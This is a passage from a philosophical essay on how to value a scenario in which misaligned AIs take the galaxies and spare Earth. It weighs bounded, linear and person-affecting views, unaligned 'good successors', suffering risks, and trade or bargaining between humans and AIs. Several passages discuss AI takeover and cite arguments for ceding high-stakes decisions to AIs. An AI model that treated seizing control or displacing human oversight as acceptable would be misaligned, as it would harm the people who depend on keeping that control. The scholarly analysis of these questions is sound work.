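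Refusing that gamble shows only that the utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of the best future. To show that the utopia is nearly as valuable, one would also have to refuse much better odds. Someone who refuses a 50% chance of the best future must think that the utopia is at least half as valuable.

The simplest theory that fits such intuitions is what MacAskill and Assadi call bounded total utilitarianism:

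*V* = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ).

Here *v*₁ is the first person's wellbeing, *v*₂ the second's and so on, with zero for anyone who never exists. The function *f* rises with total wellbeing but never passes a ceiling. One such function is *V* = *x*/(*x* + *k*), where *x* is the number of good lives and *k* is the number of lives at which *V* is half its ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.8 as an illustrative score for the common-sense utopia. If Earth has 10¹⁸ lives, that score requires a *k* of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The cosmos would hold about a hundred million billion times as many lives and score almost exactly 1, so *p* is 80%.

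This depends heavily on how many people Earth supports. If the population stayed at eight billion, there would be 8 × 10¹⁶ lives, and the same formula would give a *p* of only 24%. A hundred billion human bodies would use only about one part in 20,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but there might not be enough room for farms, forests and everyone's homes. The spared-Earth outcome also guarantees much less than the utopia, because the AIs leave people alone, and people would have to end war, poverty and cruelty to animals themselves.

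MacAskill and Assadi also note that a bounded view can make the long-term future both important and easy to get right only if the ceiling lies within a fairly narrow range. If ten billion good lives were enough to get halfway to the ceiling, the roughly hundred billion people who have already lived could have brought the world to about 91% of it, assuming their lives were good, and human extinction tomorrow would then be a very small loss.

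A ceiling on value does have a theoretical advantage, because it prevents tiny chances of enormous futures from outweighing everything else. In the St Petersburg game, for example, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The prizes grow as fast as their chances shrink, so the expected prize is infinite, and someone who valued prizes linearly would pay any price to play. If the value of prizes has a ceiling, the game is worth only a modest amount.

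### What else exists in the universe

A bounded view has the awkward consequence that the value of what happens on Earth depends on what has happened elsewhere. Philosophers call this a failure of *separability*. Suppose that the universe already contains *B* good lives, that Earth would add *e* and that the cosmos would add *c*. With the formula above,

*p* = (*e*/*c*) × (*B* + *c* + *k*) / (*B* + *e* + *k*).

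When *B* is zero, *p* is 80%, as before. If astronomers discovered that an alien utopia with 10¹⁸ lives had flourished and died out long ago in a distant galaxy, *p* would drop to 44%. It seems absurd that this discovery should affect whether to press the button. MacAskill and Assadi make the same objection to letting the welfare of ancient societies affect what it is best to do today.

There may be very many such civilisations, since the whole universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe. If they have lived 10³⁰ good lives, *p* falls to one in a trillion. At 10⁴⁰, it falls to *e*/*c*, or 10⁻¹⁷, the same as on a linear view. MacAskill and Assadi explain that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and humanity's possible contribution may be a very short stretch.

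This argument depends on the shape of the curve. Their own example of a bounded function, the hyperbolic tangent, flattens much faster than *x*/(*x* + *k*). If a large background has already pushed the world onto the flat part of that curve, the value of adding Earth and the value of adding the cosmos shrink by about the same factor, so *p* doesn't fall towards the linear figure. With the hyperbolic tangent, the argument works only if the curve starts to bend far beyond the total that the universe already contains.

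One could avoid the issue by putting the ceiling on the difference humanity makes and leaving aliens out of the sum. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this creates a worse problem. Someone who cares only about the difference humanity makes can prefer an option that gives the universe a worse chance of reaching every level of value than the alternative does. That is hard to reconcile with an impartial concern for how things go.

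### Bad things without a floor

A limit on how good the world can be is much more plausible than a limit on how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone can let this happen or take a gamble that will either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times as large. If badness were already close to its limit, the larger hell would hardly be worse, and the gamble would be attractive even if the larger hell were the likelier outcome. Most people don't find it attractive at those odds. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of the larger hell is below 10%.

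But a theory with a ceiling on value and no floor can make survival itself look like a mistake. Suppose that one good solar system comes close to the ceiling, while 10²² hellish star systems are 10²² times as bad as one. Then even a one in 10²² chance of the hellish cosmos would outweigh the prospect of utopia. On this view, a guaranteed spared Earth could be better than an ordinary human expansion with a small risk of going horribly wrong. AIs that already occupy the stars would prevent humans from ever spreading misery there, and if the AIs' projects really are worth nothing, they contain no suffering.

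Even a very good expansion might score badly under one of the two ways of combining good and bad that MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish. This method adds up the goods and the bads separately, applies a bounded function to each total, and then combines the results. If a civilisation fills 10²² star systems and devotes only one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, it contains one star system's worth of bads. If a star system of goods scores 0.8, a star system of equally weighty bads scores −0.8. The civilisation's goods score nearly 1, so its overall score is about 0.2, lower than the 0.8 of a flawless spared Earth.

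The alternative is to subtract the bads from the goods before applying the function. The magnificent civilisation then scores nearly 1, which is much more sensible. But a future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them out, scores 0, the same as extinction. Adding one utopia around one star would make that future nearly ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this implausible too. They conclude that few bounded views make a great future easy to achieve, and that those few have serious faults. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to show that Earth alone would be nearly enough, although the intuition behind the common-sense utopia may be stronger than any of the formulas meant to capture it.

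### Person-affecting views

If the AIs take the stars, the 10³⁵ people of the flourishing cosmos never exist, so on a person-affecting view they lose nothing. Later generations on Earth lose nothing either, because different people would have been born in the other history (the non-identity problem). Gustafsson and Kosonen point out in *Prudential Longtermism* that this seems to leave only those already alive, and perhaps those born very soon, who could be worse off.

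For them, what matters is how well their own lives go. If we measure this by years of good life remaining, and they have about 40 years left on average in either outcome, pressing the button would risk their lives for nothing. On this version, the spared-Earth outcome is a success and *p* is 100%, meaning that no gamble that carries any risk of extinction is worth taking.

The answer changes if the stars could give living people something that Earth could not. Bostrom raised this possibility in 2003. He estimated that sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each living person's life, a loss he considered similar in scale to those from poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people then alive would survive long enough to use the resources of the cosmos, perhaps gaining billions of years of subjective experience and much greater mental powers.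 Losing the cosmos could be an enormous loss for them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom focuses on lifespan and asks when to build superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. He assumes that it would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, the average number of years people would have left without it. Any risk below about 97% meets this condition. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

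Applied to the button, the same figures give a *p* of 40/1,400, or about 3%, if the flourishing cosmos comes with a cure for ageing and the spared Earth doesn't. Gustafsson and Kosonen assume a slightly higher death rate, 0.13% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 770 years and a *p* of about 5%. Most people also value extra years less as they accumulate. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. If the value of *n* years grows as *n*^0.74, in line with a typical estimate he takes from health economics, the 3% figure rises to about 7%.

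But curing ageing doesn't require a galaxy's resources. Humans might find the cure themselves or buy it from the AIs, and then everyone would have 1,400 years in both outcomes and *p* would return to 100%. Earth receives about 200,000 times as much power from the sun as all human bodies use. The stars would matter to existing people only if resources far beyond that could keep improving their lives. Bostrom is unsure whether they could. He notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, but also that future technology might let people turn wealth into longer life and greater mental capacity. If a living person could have a billion good years in the cosmos and only 1,400 on Earth, *p* would be about one in 700,000.

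Such a long life may not benefit the person who starts it. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider people whose minds run on computers and change gradually over millions of years. A very distant future self still matters to the original person if an unbroken chain of memories between them is enough, but may matter no more than a stranger if direct memory is required. Some philosophers worry instead about boredom. Larry Temkin has complained that he no longer enjoys his favourite rock music much because he has played it so often. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that he should try some new music.

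Bostrom also discusses the "full cup" view, on which a life is more or less complete after about seventy years and more time adds little. If so, losing the stars would hardly matter to people now alive. He rejects this view, suggesting that life seems long enough by old age mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

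People care about what happens after they die. They may want their grandchildren to do well, which would be possible on Earth. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many people's activities get some of their value from the expectation that later generations will carry them on. Most of these activities, including medicine and music, could continue on an Earth with a billion years ahead of it. The exceptions are projects that reach beyond Earth, so someone who has devoted their life to human settlement of other stars would see that work fail.

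In *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), Carl Shulman suggests that the whole cosmos could matter even on a person-affecting view. He considers "necessary people", who will exist whatever we choose. If technology could copy a mind, and each copy counted as a continuation of the original person, the people alive today could multiply until they filled the galaxies, so the lost lives would be theirs. This argument fails if dividing a person in this way ends their life and creates new people. Shulman also notes that aliens in distant galaxies may already exist, beyond the reach of anything we have done so far. If they live long enough to meet whatever comes from Earth, it matters to them whether that is a civilisation that helps them or AIs that don't care about them.

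### Objections to counting only existing people

On a strict person-affecting view, if everyone now alive became infertile but otherwise lived happily to the end, there would be little to regret beyond the disappointment of the living. To many people, the end of humanity seems much worse than that. The view could also have justified reckless gambles in the past. If a medieval king had believed that an elixir had a 3% chance of letting his subjects live for 1,400 years and would otherwise kill every human being, the view would have favored using it because it raised their expected years of life, and probably nobody would have lived after that.

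A common revision, the asymmetric view, holds that creating a happy person doesn't make the world better, but creating a miserable one makes it worse. This avoids the conclusion that bringing people into lives of torment is harmless, but it still doesn't imply that losing the stars is a loss. It adds a reason to prefer the outcome in which only Earth is spared, since even a flourishing cosmos would probably contain some miserable lives.

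Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses a person-affecting view to analyse when to develop superintelligence. In a preface to the online version, he explains that he had planned to analyse the question from an impersonal perspective too but left that out because of length, and that the best timing all things considered depends on factors the paper doesn't cover. Even so, Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

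The change of perspective greatly affects how the spared-Earth outcome is judged. In 2003, Bostrom urged utilitarians to make avoiding the loss of the cosmos their top priority. In 2026, he says that under the assumptions of his simple model, even a 100% chance of building a superintelligence with the wrong goals might be tolerable, because it is far from certain that it would kill everyone. If it spared people and they lived for centuries, existing people would have benefited overall.

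### When one is unsure which theory is right

The button gives these results:

| View | Lowest acceptable chance of a flourishing cosmos |
|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Bounded, with 100 billion people on Earth | 80% |
| Bounded, with eight billion people on Earth | 24% |
| Bounded, with 10⁴⁰ good lives elsewhere | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Person-affecting, with equal lifespans in both outcomes | 100% |
| Person-affecting, with a cure for ageing only in the cosmos | 3% |

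Suppose someone thinks three of these views are equally likely to be right: the linear view, the bounded view that gives 80%, and the person-affecting view that gives 100%. They might decide by averaging the value of each outcome across the three, but that requires a common scale, which the theories don't supply. As with a temperature scale, one can freely choose a theory's zero and the size of its units. Nothing within the linear view settles how many of its units equal one unit of the bounded view.

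One option is to set the value of extinction at 0 and the flourishing cosmos at 1 under every theory. The spared Earth then scores 10⁻¹⁷, 0.8 and 1 under the three theories. The average is 0.6, so the button is worth pressing only if the chance of a flourishing cosmos is above 60%. MacAskill and Moorhouse get a similar answer, about 53%, from a different set of three theories.

They also explain that this method goes wrong when the universe turns out to be larger than we thought. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had believed. Under this method, the best possible future still scores 1 on a linear view, so everything of a familiar size now scores less than a billionth of what it did before. Someone choosing between two policies on Earth would then have to all but ignore the linear view.

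The theories could instead be scaled to give something familiar the same value. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests the badness of a stubbed toe, but the difference between extinction and a spared Earth would also work. If extinction scores 0 and the spared Earth scores 1 on every theory, the flourishing cosmos scores 10¹⁷ on the linear view, 1.25 on the bounded view and 1 on the person-affecting view. The average is about 3 × 10¹⁶, so *p* is 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the button is worth pressing at almost any odds.

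Under this method, the theory on which the most is at stake determines the decision. Someone who gave the linear view a probability of only one in a million would still get a *p* of about one in a hundred billion. MacAskill and Assadi point out that one might also give some credence to a theory on which the best use of resources produces a thousand times as much value as the average of the bottom 90% of uses, somewhat less to one on which it produces a hundred thousand times as much, and so on. If the stakes grow faster than the credence shrinks, the average across theories has no finite value.

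A compromise is to scale the theories so that each one's scores have the same standard deviation across the possible futures. The result depends on how likely those futures are. If extinction, a spared Earth and a flourishing cosmos are equally likely, *p* is about 61%. If the flourishing cosmos has only a 1% chance and the other two share the rest equally, *p* falls to about 27%. On a linear view, nearly all the variation in value then comes from the flourishing cosmos, and equalising the standard deviations gives that rare outcome a very high score.

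Adding the possibility of a terrible future can reverse the order of the options. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. One of their three theories has a ceiling on value but almost no floor, and scores the worst future at −10,000. If the scores are scaled so that the gap between extinction and the best future is the same under all three theories, that score makes the bold plan far worse than extinction. If they are instead scaled so that the worst future is equally bad under the linear theory and the one with almost no floor, the linear theory's scores grow ten thousandfold, and the bold plan comes out about ten times better than the cautious one. Equalising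 the spread of scores leaves the two plans nearly level.

MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no firm conclusion about which method is right, but they think that under the most plausible methods, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on a linear view than on a bounded one. That would make losing the stars more serious than the 60% figure implies. One reply they mention is that people with different theories might agree, before knowing what kind of universe they live in, to let each theory guide decisions where its supporters have the most to gain. Those with a linear view would ask for influence in universes where far more value is within reach than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount, and would give up most of their influence here in return.

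## What the resources would be worth in other hands, and whether humans could trade for a share

On a linear view, a spared Earth is almost as bad as extinction only if the AIs' own projects are worth nothing. Suppose again that a spared Earth holds 10¹⁸ good lives and a flourishing cosmos 10³⁵. If the AIs' use of the cosmos were worth even a billionth as much as the flourishing one, it would add as much value as 10²⁶ good lives, a hundred million times as much as everything on Earth. If their use were bad by the same amount, the outcome would be far worse than an empty universe. The value of the AIs' projects matters less on the bounded view that gives a spared Earth a score of 0.8, because good projects could add at most another 0.2, though bad ones could still do great damage.

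Alien goals, which humans would not share even on reflection, could still lead to something good. People can value someone else's enjoyment without enjoying the same things. For example, a person with no wish to calculate pi might still be glad that a mind in another galaxy loves doing it. And if there are moral facts that humans would never discover, alien goals might be good in ways that humans would never appreciate.

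### Good successors

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which *unaligned* AIs, meaning AIs that don't try to do what humans want, people should be happy to see inherit the universe. He considered only how such AIs would use other stars and galaxies, not what they would do on Earth.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction scores 0 and the future with an aligned AI scores 1, the future with a good successor must score more than 0.9. He was very unsure how real AIs would do, but his best guess was that unaligned AIs pursuing their own ends would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. He thought more reflection might move this figure to zero or above 90%. On a linear view, 25% would raise the score of the spared-Earth outcome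 from 10⁻¹⁷ to about 0.25.

Christiano thinks optimists tend to picture AIs as humanity's children, who will spread through space and make strange art of their own. He considers it just as accurate to compare them to corporations. An automated PepsiCo might fill the galaxies with whatever its pursuit of profit had turned into. That could have moral value, but it isn't obvious that it would.

Christiano's argument that some unaligned AIs would be good successors begins with aliens. He would be uneasy about the people of Earth harming the people of Alpha Centauri for their own gain, much as he would be if one country did this to another. He then imagines a civilisation that cannot safely build an aligned AI, and instead simulates the evolution of life until an intelligent species appears, then gives that species control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its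 own world and receive one from whoever had simulated it. He thinks this shuffle would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction.

Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting a new world and keeping the old one. To prevent this, the simulators would first test whether the new species would hand over control in the same situation. If only one species in ten would, they would need to simulate about ten species to find it.

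Christiano concedes that the plan is insane as a practical proposal. He uses it to argue that a mind produced by the same kind of process as ours would probably be a good successor, even if the details differed. He doubts, for example, that it would matter much if the simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones. But companies train AIs in a completely different way, so the argument gives little reassurance about them. Christiano would still prefer an aligned AI, because it would let humans think longer before making an irreversible choice.

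One commenter objected that a simulated species chosen for its kindness would be a good successor only because its values resembled ours. It would then be effectively aligned, so its goals would not be alien in the sense that the spared-Earth outcome requires.

### Minds and what they make

An AI could be conscious and still do nothing worthwhile with the galaxies. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on Christiano's essay, discusses his distinction between an AI whose preferences are morally desirable and one that is a *moral patient*, a being that can suffer in ways that matter morally. Christiano thinks the long-run future depends mostly on the first property. He worries that people will confuse the two, especially if companies design AIs to be likeable, and that sympathy for an AI will lead them to approve of whatever it wants to do.

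If an AI filled space with happy copies of itself, its own consciousness would matter a great deal. But an AI may have no reason to make such copies, or even to keep itself running. On the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares uses a parable to answer people who expect an AI's creations to be valuable because they will be complex. In the parable, an AI fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that nobody watches. The puppets are vaguely human, and no two speak the same lines. The AI never had feelings, and it took itself apart long ago to leave more resources for puppets.

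Some people ask why only human values should count. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about minds of every kind, including those with values nothing like ours, and that they want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They object to giving the whole universe to a mind that would make it uniform. A diverse civilisation could safely include a few minds that cared nothing for diversity, which might even add something interesting.

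According to *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future*, Soares gives a 90% chance that a universe run by a misaligned superintelligence would largely lack conscious experience, and a 10% chance that it would be good on balance. To show that great power does not require consciousness, he imagines a time machine that tries random actions and resets the universe unless it ends up full of paperclips. The machine always produces this result without thinking or feeling anything. Real AIs do something much more like thinking, so the example doesn't show that they will lack consciousness, only that they could.

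*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is less pessimistic. It attributes the belief that unaligned AIs would produce almost nothing of value to the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser and the assumption that an AI will have alien or random preferences unless people make extraordinary efforts to align it. Some AIs that do not fit the stereotype would have goals that humans would come to share, so they would fall outside the spared-Earth outcome. The relevant AIs have goals that humans would never adopt, but pursuing those goals involves something good, such as enjoyment.

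Some value might also arise as a by-product. Forethought observes that almost any plan involves acquiring knowledge and building impressive things, which may be good in themselves. But AIs that wanted knowledge only as a means would acquire less of it than they could, just as someone who only wants to be well read ends up with far fewer books than someone who loves owning them. On a linear view, a by-product could be worth far more than everything on Earth and still be a tiny fraction of what was possible.

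The size of the loss also depends on what humans would have done with the galaxies. After long reflection, humans, AIs and aliens might broadly agree about what is good, or there might be almost no agreement, even among humans. Forethought finds either outcome more plausible than the common assumption that humans would agree with each other while AIs and aliens reached other conclusions. Even two people who both accept classical utilitarianism might disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If nearly everyone, human or not, would want something different, then any given person would also see most galaxies in human hands as wasted. If superintelligences took the galaxies, that person would lose only the part that they, or the few people who agreed with them, would have controlled.

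The writer Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans should hand over most high-stakes decisions to AIs, provided the AIs consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He thinks this would be much better than keeping humans in control. Such AIs might start with alien goals but later give them up.

### Projects that contain suffering

A galaxy full of paperclips would contain no suffering, but a galaxy put to other uses might. Sotala and Gloor argue that severe suffering on an astronomical scale is a risk comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that people with many different values share an interest in preventing it.

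A superintelligence could cause such suffering without being cruel. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that built robots or smaller programs to carry out its plans might therefore make them capable of pain if that made them work better. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI is more likely to create huge numbers that do.

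On a linear view, suffering of this kind in a tiny fraction of the cosmos would cancel out everything good on Earth. Suppose the AIs devote a fraction *f* of the cosmos to minds whose lives are as bad as flourishing lives would be good. The outcome is then worth 10¹⁸ − *f* × 10³⁵ good lives, which is negative if *f* exceeds 10⁻¹⁷. With 10²² stars within reach, that fraction is about 100,000 stars.

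Engineered minds might also feel more intensely than we can. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal can improve those chances as much. Designers could create minds with pleasures as strong as the worst pains, and perhaps with bliss or misery beyond anything humans experience.

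The AIs' respect for human rights would not protect these minds, because they are not human, but a broader constraint might. Nozick holds that people have claims even against those who created them, and this would cover anything the AIs made that counted as a person. On a linear view, whether the AIs' constraint covered such beings could matter far more than whether humans kept one planet or a whole galaxy.

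### Neighbours who love paperclips

Even if the AIs' projects were worthless, humans might not be entitled to stop them by force. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two fears about AIs with different values. One is that they will kill people and take their things. The other is that they will gain so much power that the future contains what they want instead of what we want.

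To examine the second fear on its own, Carlsmith imagines a group of humans whose great passion is making paperclips. They obey every law, treat everyone kindly and keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their back gardens. A liberal society has no more reason to stop them than to stop stamp collectors. But they are cleverer and better organised than other people, and through honest trade that benefits everyone, they gradually become richer and more powerful than all other groups combined. They will always respect their neighbours' rights, and everyone else will keep a garden that is huge by today's standards, but most of the future's resources will become paperclips.

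This is the spared-Earth outcome with humans in the place of AIs. Carlsmith thinks it would be a "catastrophic waste of potential", but very different from a massacre. He denies that distant galaxies are "ours" in any meaningful sense, and compares the dispute over them to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land. People may fight an invader in ways that would be wrong against a rival who is about to reach empty land first.

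Carlsmith wants humans to be "nice" to agents with different values, which involves giving some weight to what those agents want simply because they want it. If someone woke up in a civilisation of peaceful aliens who spent everything they had on paperclips, with no suffering and very little happiness, Carlsmith thinks it would probably be right to leave the aliens mostly alone, even if that person could take over. He is open to treating AIs this way even if they are not conscious, partly because he doubts that our present concept of consciousness can carry so much moral weight.

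Carlsmith's tolerance has limits. A liberal society lets people do as they like at home but does not let them torture their children, and he would protect digital minds in the same way. By this standard, AIs that filled galaxies with suffering would have no claim to be left alone, although humans confined to Earth could not stop them.

The comparison with human neighbours who love paperclips is weaker when people are still deciding whether to build the AIs. Those neighbours already exist, and tolerating them does not oblige anyone to create more. Carlsmith agrees that people should not create AIs with different values until they are much better prepared to deal with them. He also does not think niceness is enough for a good future. Everyone could obey every law while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared, so these things will last only if someone with enough power wants them.

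### Bostrom's Milky Way reserve

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that people tell a superintelligence to do whatever is right, and that the right action is whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert everything within reach into *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom also discusses a future in which humans keep only a tiny share of the universe, as in this scenario, but the rest goes to what is morally best.

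Bostrom would rather keep a small reserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and animals could thrive for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be full of pleasure. He argues that this would be nearly as good, proportionally, as filling every galaxy with pleasure, and that someone could prefer it while still giving morality great weight.

Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replies that the proportion is irrelevant because choosing the reserve affects only what happens in the Milky Way. The choice might be for 10²⁴ thriving beings there over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If pleasure is all that matters, this would be far worse than every wrong anyone has ever committed on Earth. Haggstrom suggests that pointing to the other galaxies may be as misguided as excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's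 preference for the reserve, but he doesn't see how it is consistent with taking morality seriously.

The size of the human share isn't enough to judge how good a future would be. Humans keep the Milky Way both in Bostrom's reserve and in one version of the spared-Earth outcome. In Bostrom's case, the rest of the universe becomes hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, and that twice as much is twice as good, would call that outcome nearly perfect, because only the human galaxy would be wasted. If the AIs in the spared-Earth outcome used the rest to calculate pi, the same person would call it nearly worthless, because nothing outside the human galaxy would have any value. Someone who also cares about friendship and knowledge might find a universe of hedonium almost as barren as a universe of paperclips.

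Shulman and Bostrom consider a similar division that doesn't assume that only pleasure matters. They think it will be possible to create *super-beneficiaries*, beings that get far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans do. A digital mind could run thousands of times faster than a human brain and would not need food or housing. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

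Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary humans, they suggest it might be at least 90% as good as humans getting everything, because everyone would be so rich. The split is therefore an attractive hedge for anyone unsure which standard is right. But 0.01% of the reachable galaxies is about two million galaxies, so the 90% estimate may not apply to humans who have only one planet.

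### Moral trade

Two parties who want very different things may reach a division like this by trading. Forethought gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has only a small share of the world's wealth, but he could acquire most of the coins because he values them more than most of their owners do. People can also trade for moral reasons. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved. Trade could also lead to Forethought's division of the galaxies, with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a utilitarian one everywhere else, even if one group started with much less than the other.

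Forethought therefore thinks a very good future could require only that a minority reach the correct moral view, want to act on it and be able to trade with everyone else. This minority could be as small as one person in a million, if its members had average power. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1% of what it could be. After considering arguments like these, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

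In the spared-Earth outcome, the minority with the correct view would have to include some of the AIs, because humans would have so little to trade. If those AIs held a millionth of the galaxies, they would have about 20,000 galaxies.

Forethought expects that some reasons to trade would remain even in a very advanced society. Humans might care most about the stars near Earth, while AIs might not mind which galaxies they had. Groups would also differ in how soon they wanted resources. Superintelligences might also be able to write contracts that nobody could break.

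Some pairs of values are *resource-compatible*, meaning that the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. Each might see little point in the other's ideal world, but both could be content with a society of people who were blissful and wise. Forethought calls this kind of joint product a "hybrid good".

Trade achieves much less between two groups that both have linear views and don't discount the future. Each wants every galaxy for its own purposes, so one side's gain is usually the other's loss. A hybrid good that both sides value could help. Suppose that using a galaxy for the hybrid gives each side a fraction *h* of the value it would get by using the galaxy exactly as it liked. With two galaxies, each side gets 2*h* if both are used for the hybrid and 1 if they take one each, so the hybrid is better only if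 *h* is more than a half. For an AI that wants digits of pi and humans who want happy lives, *h* may be close to zero.

Similar values can make trade harder. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but believe in different gods. No act of worship can serve both gods, so each might gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other believer.

### Threats

Bargaining can also leave people worse off than if they had never met. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she uses them for things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries out a threat.

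If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise good future. Suppose that each unit of suffering cancels out *w* units of happiness, and that threats turn a fraction *t* of all resources into suffering while the rest produces happiness. The total value is (1 − *t*) − *wt*, which is zero when *t* = 1/(1 + *w*). If *w* is 99, turning 1% of resources into suffering would cancel out all the happiness produced by the rest.

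Forethought thinks that if someone could prevent such threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly great future on every kind of view it considers except linear ones. If carrying out threats uses even a small but meaningful share of resources, it thinks a mostly great future is likely only on bounded views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling and don't give the bad much extra weight. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

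Side constraints would stop the AIs from threatening to kill people, but might not stop them from threatening to fill a galaxy with suffering minds, since that would violate no human's rights. Humans who held only Earth would have little worth extorting, but the AIs might threaten one another, and any suffering that resulted would still make the outcome worse.

### What humans could offer

Humans who own only Earth have little that the AIs could want. The AIs can do every job better, and they can copy human art and history from records they already have. If an AI cared only about energy and could collect it equally well anywhere, it would not trade even one ordinary star for Earth and its tiny share of sunlight.

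The AIs might give humans much more to avoid delay. About three galaxies a year become unreachable, so the AIs lose nearly 1% of a galaxy on average for each day they wait, or at least several hundred million stars. If they needed people's consent for dangerous projects near the Sun, humans could demand a lot in return for giving it quickly. This would work only if human rights covered risks as well as actual harm, and if the AIs had no safe way to launch their craft without consent. Humans would lose most of this bargaining power once the craft had left.

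An initial claim to more of the cosmos would improve humans' position far more. Suppose humans own a fraction *s* of the galaxies and trade them all to the AIs, which agree in return to convert some galaxies to producing a hybrid good. The AIs lose a fraction 1 − *h* of the value of each galaxy they convert, so they can convert up to *s*/(1 − *h*) of the total without ending up worse off. Humans then get up to *sh*/(1 − *h*) of their best possible future. If *h* is 0.9, this is nine times what they would get by keeping their galaxies. Humans who began with a tenth of the cosmos could reach 90% of their best possible future, even on a linear view. Those who began with only Earth could also multiply their share by nine, but they would still have almost nothing.

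Forethought points out that the result of bargaining also depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. In *Nash bargaining*, a standard model, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. In the spared-Earth outcome, the AIs get the galaxies without any agreement. They would gain nothing by sharing them, so humans would get none.

If humans and AIs owned the galaxies jointly, nobody could use them until both sides agreed. Suppose they choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains. If both have linear views and humans receive a fraction *s*, that product is *s*(1 − *s*), ignoring Earth, so each side gets half. If humans instead have the bounded view on which Earth alone scores 0.8, they get only about 70 of the 20 billion galaxies. That would bring them very close to the best possible score, so they would have little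 reason to hold out for more.

Some people would not need any galaxies. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author, describes someone who would be satisfied if their own "neck of the woods" were as they wanted it and the rest of the universe contained nothing morally repugnant. If the AIs spared only Earth, such people would have the chance to make Earth what they want, but they would have no guarantee about the rest of the universe. They might try to offer the AIs something in return for a promise not to create suffering minds. If keeping that promise reduced what the AIs could achieve by a thousandth, humans would have to give up about 20 million galaxies to compensate them. Humans would have roughly that many if the galaxies were divided equally among humans and AIs, with a thousand AIs for every human. If humans had only Earth to offer, they could get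 the promise only if keeping it made practically no difference to what the AIs could achieve.

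## Whether the outcome counts as an existential catastrophe

Many people who think about the long-term future treat avoiding existential catastrophe as the main way to improve it. Whether the spared-Earth outcome counts as such a catastrophe depends on the definition. Published definitions differ on whether the AIs' achievements belong to humanity's future and on what a loss should be compared with.

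### Extinction

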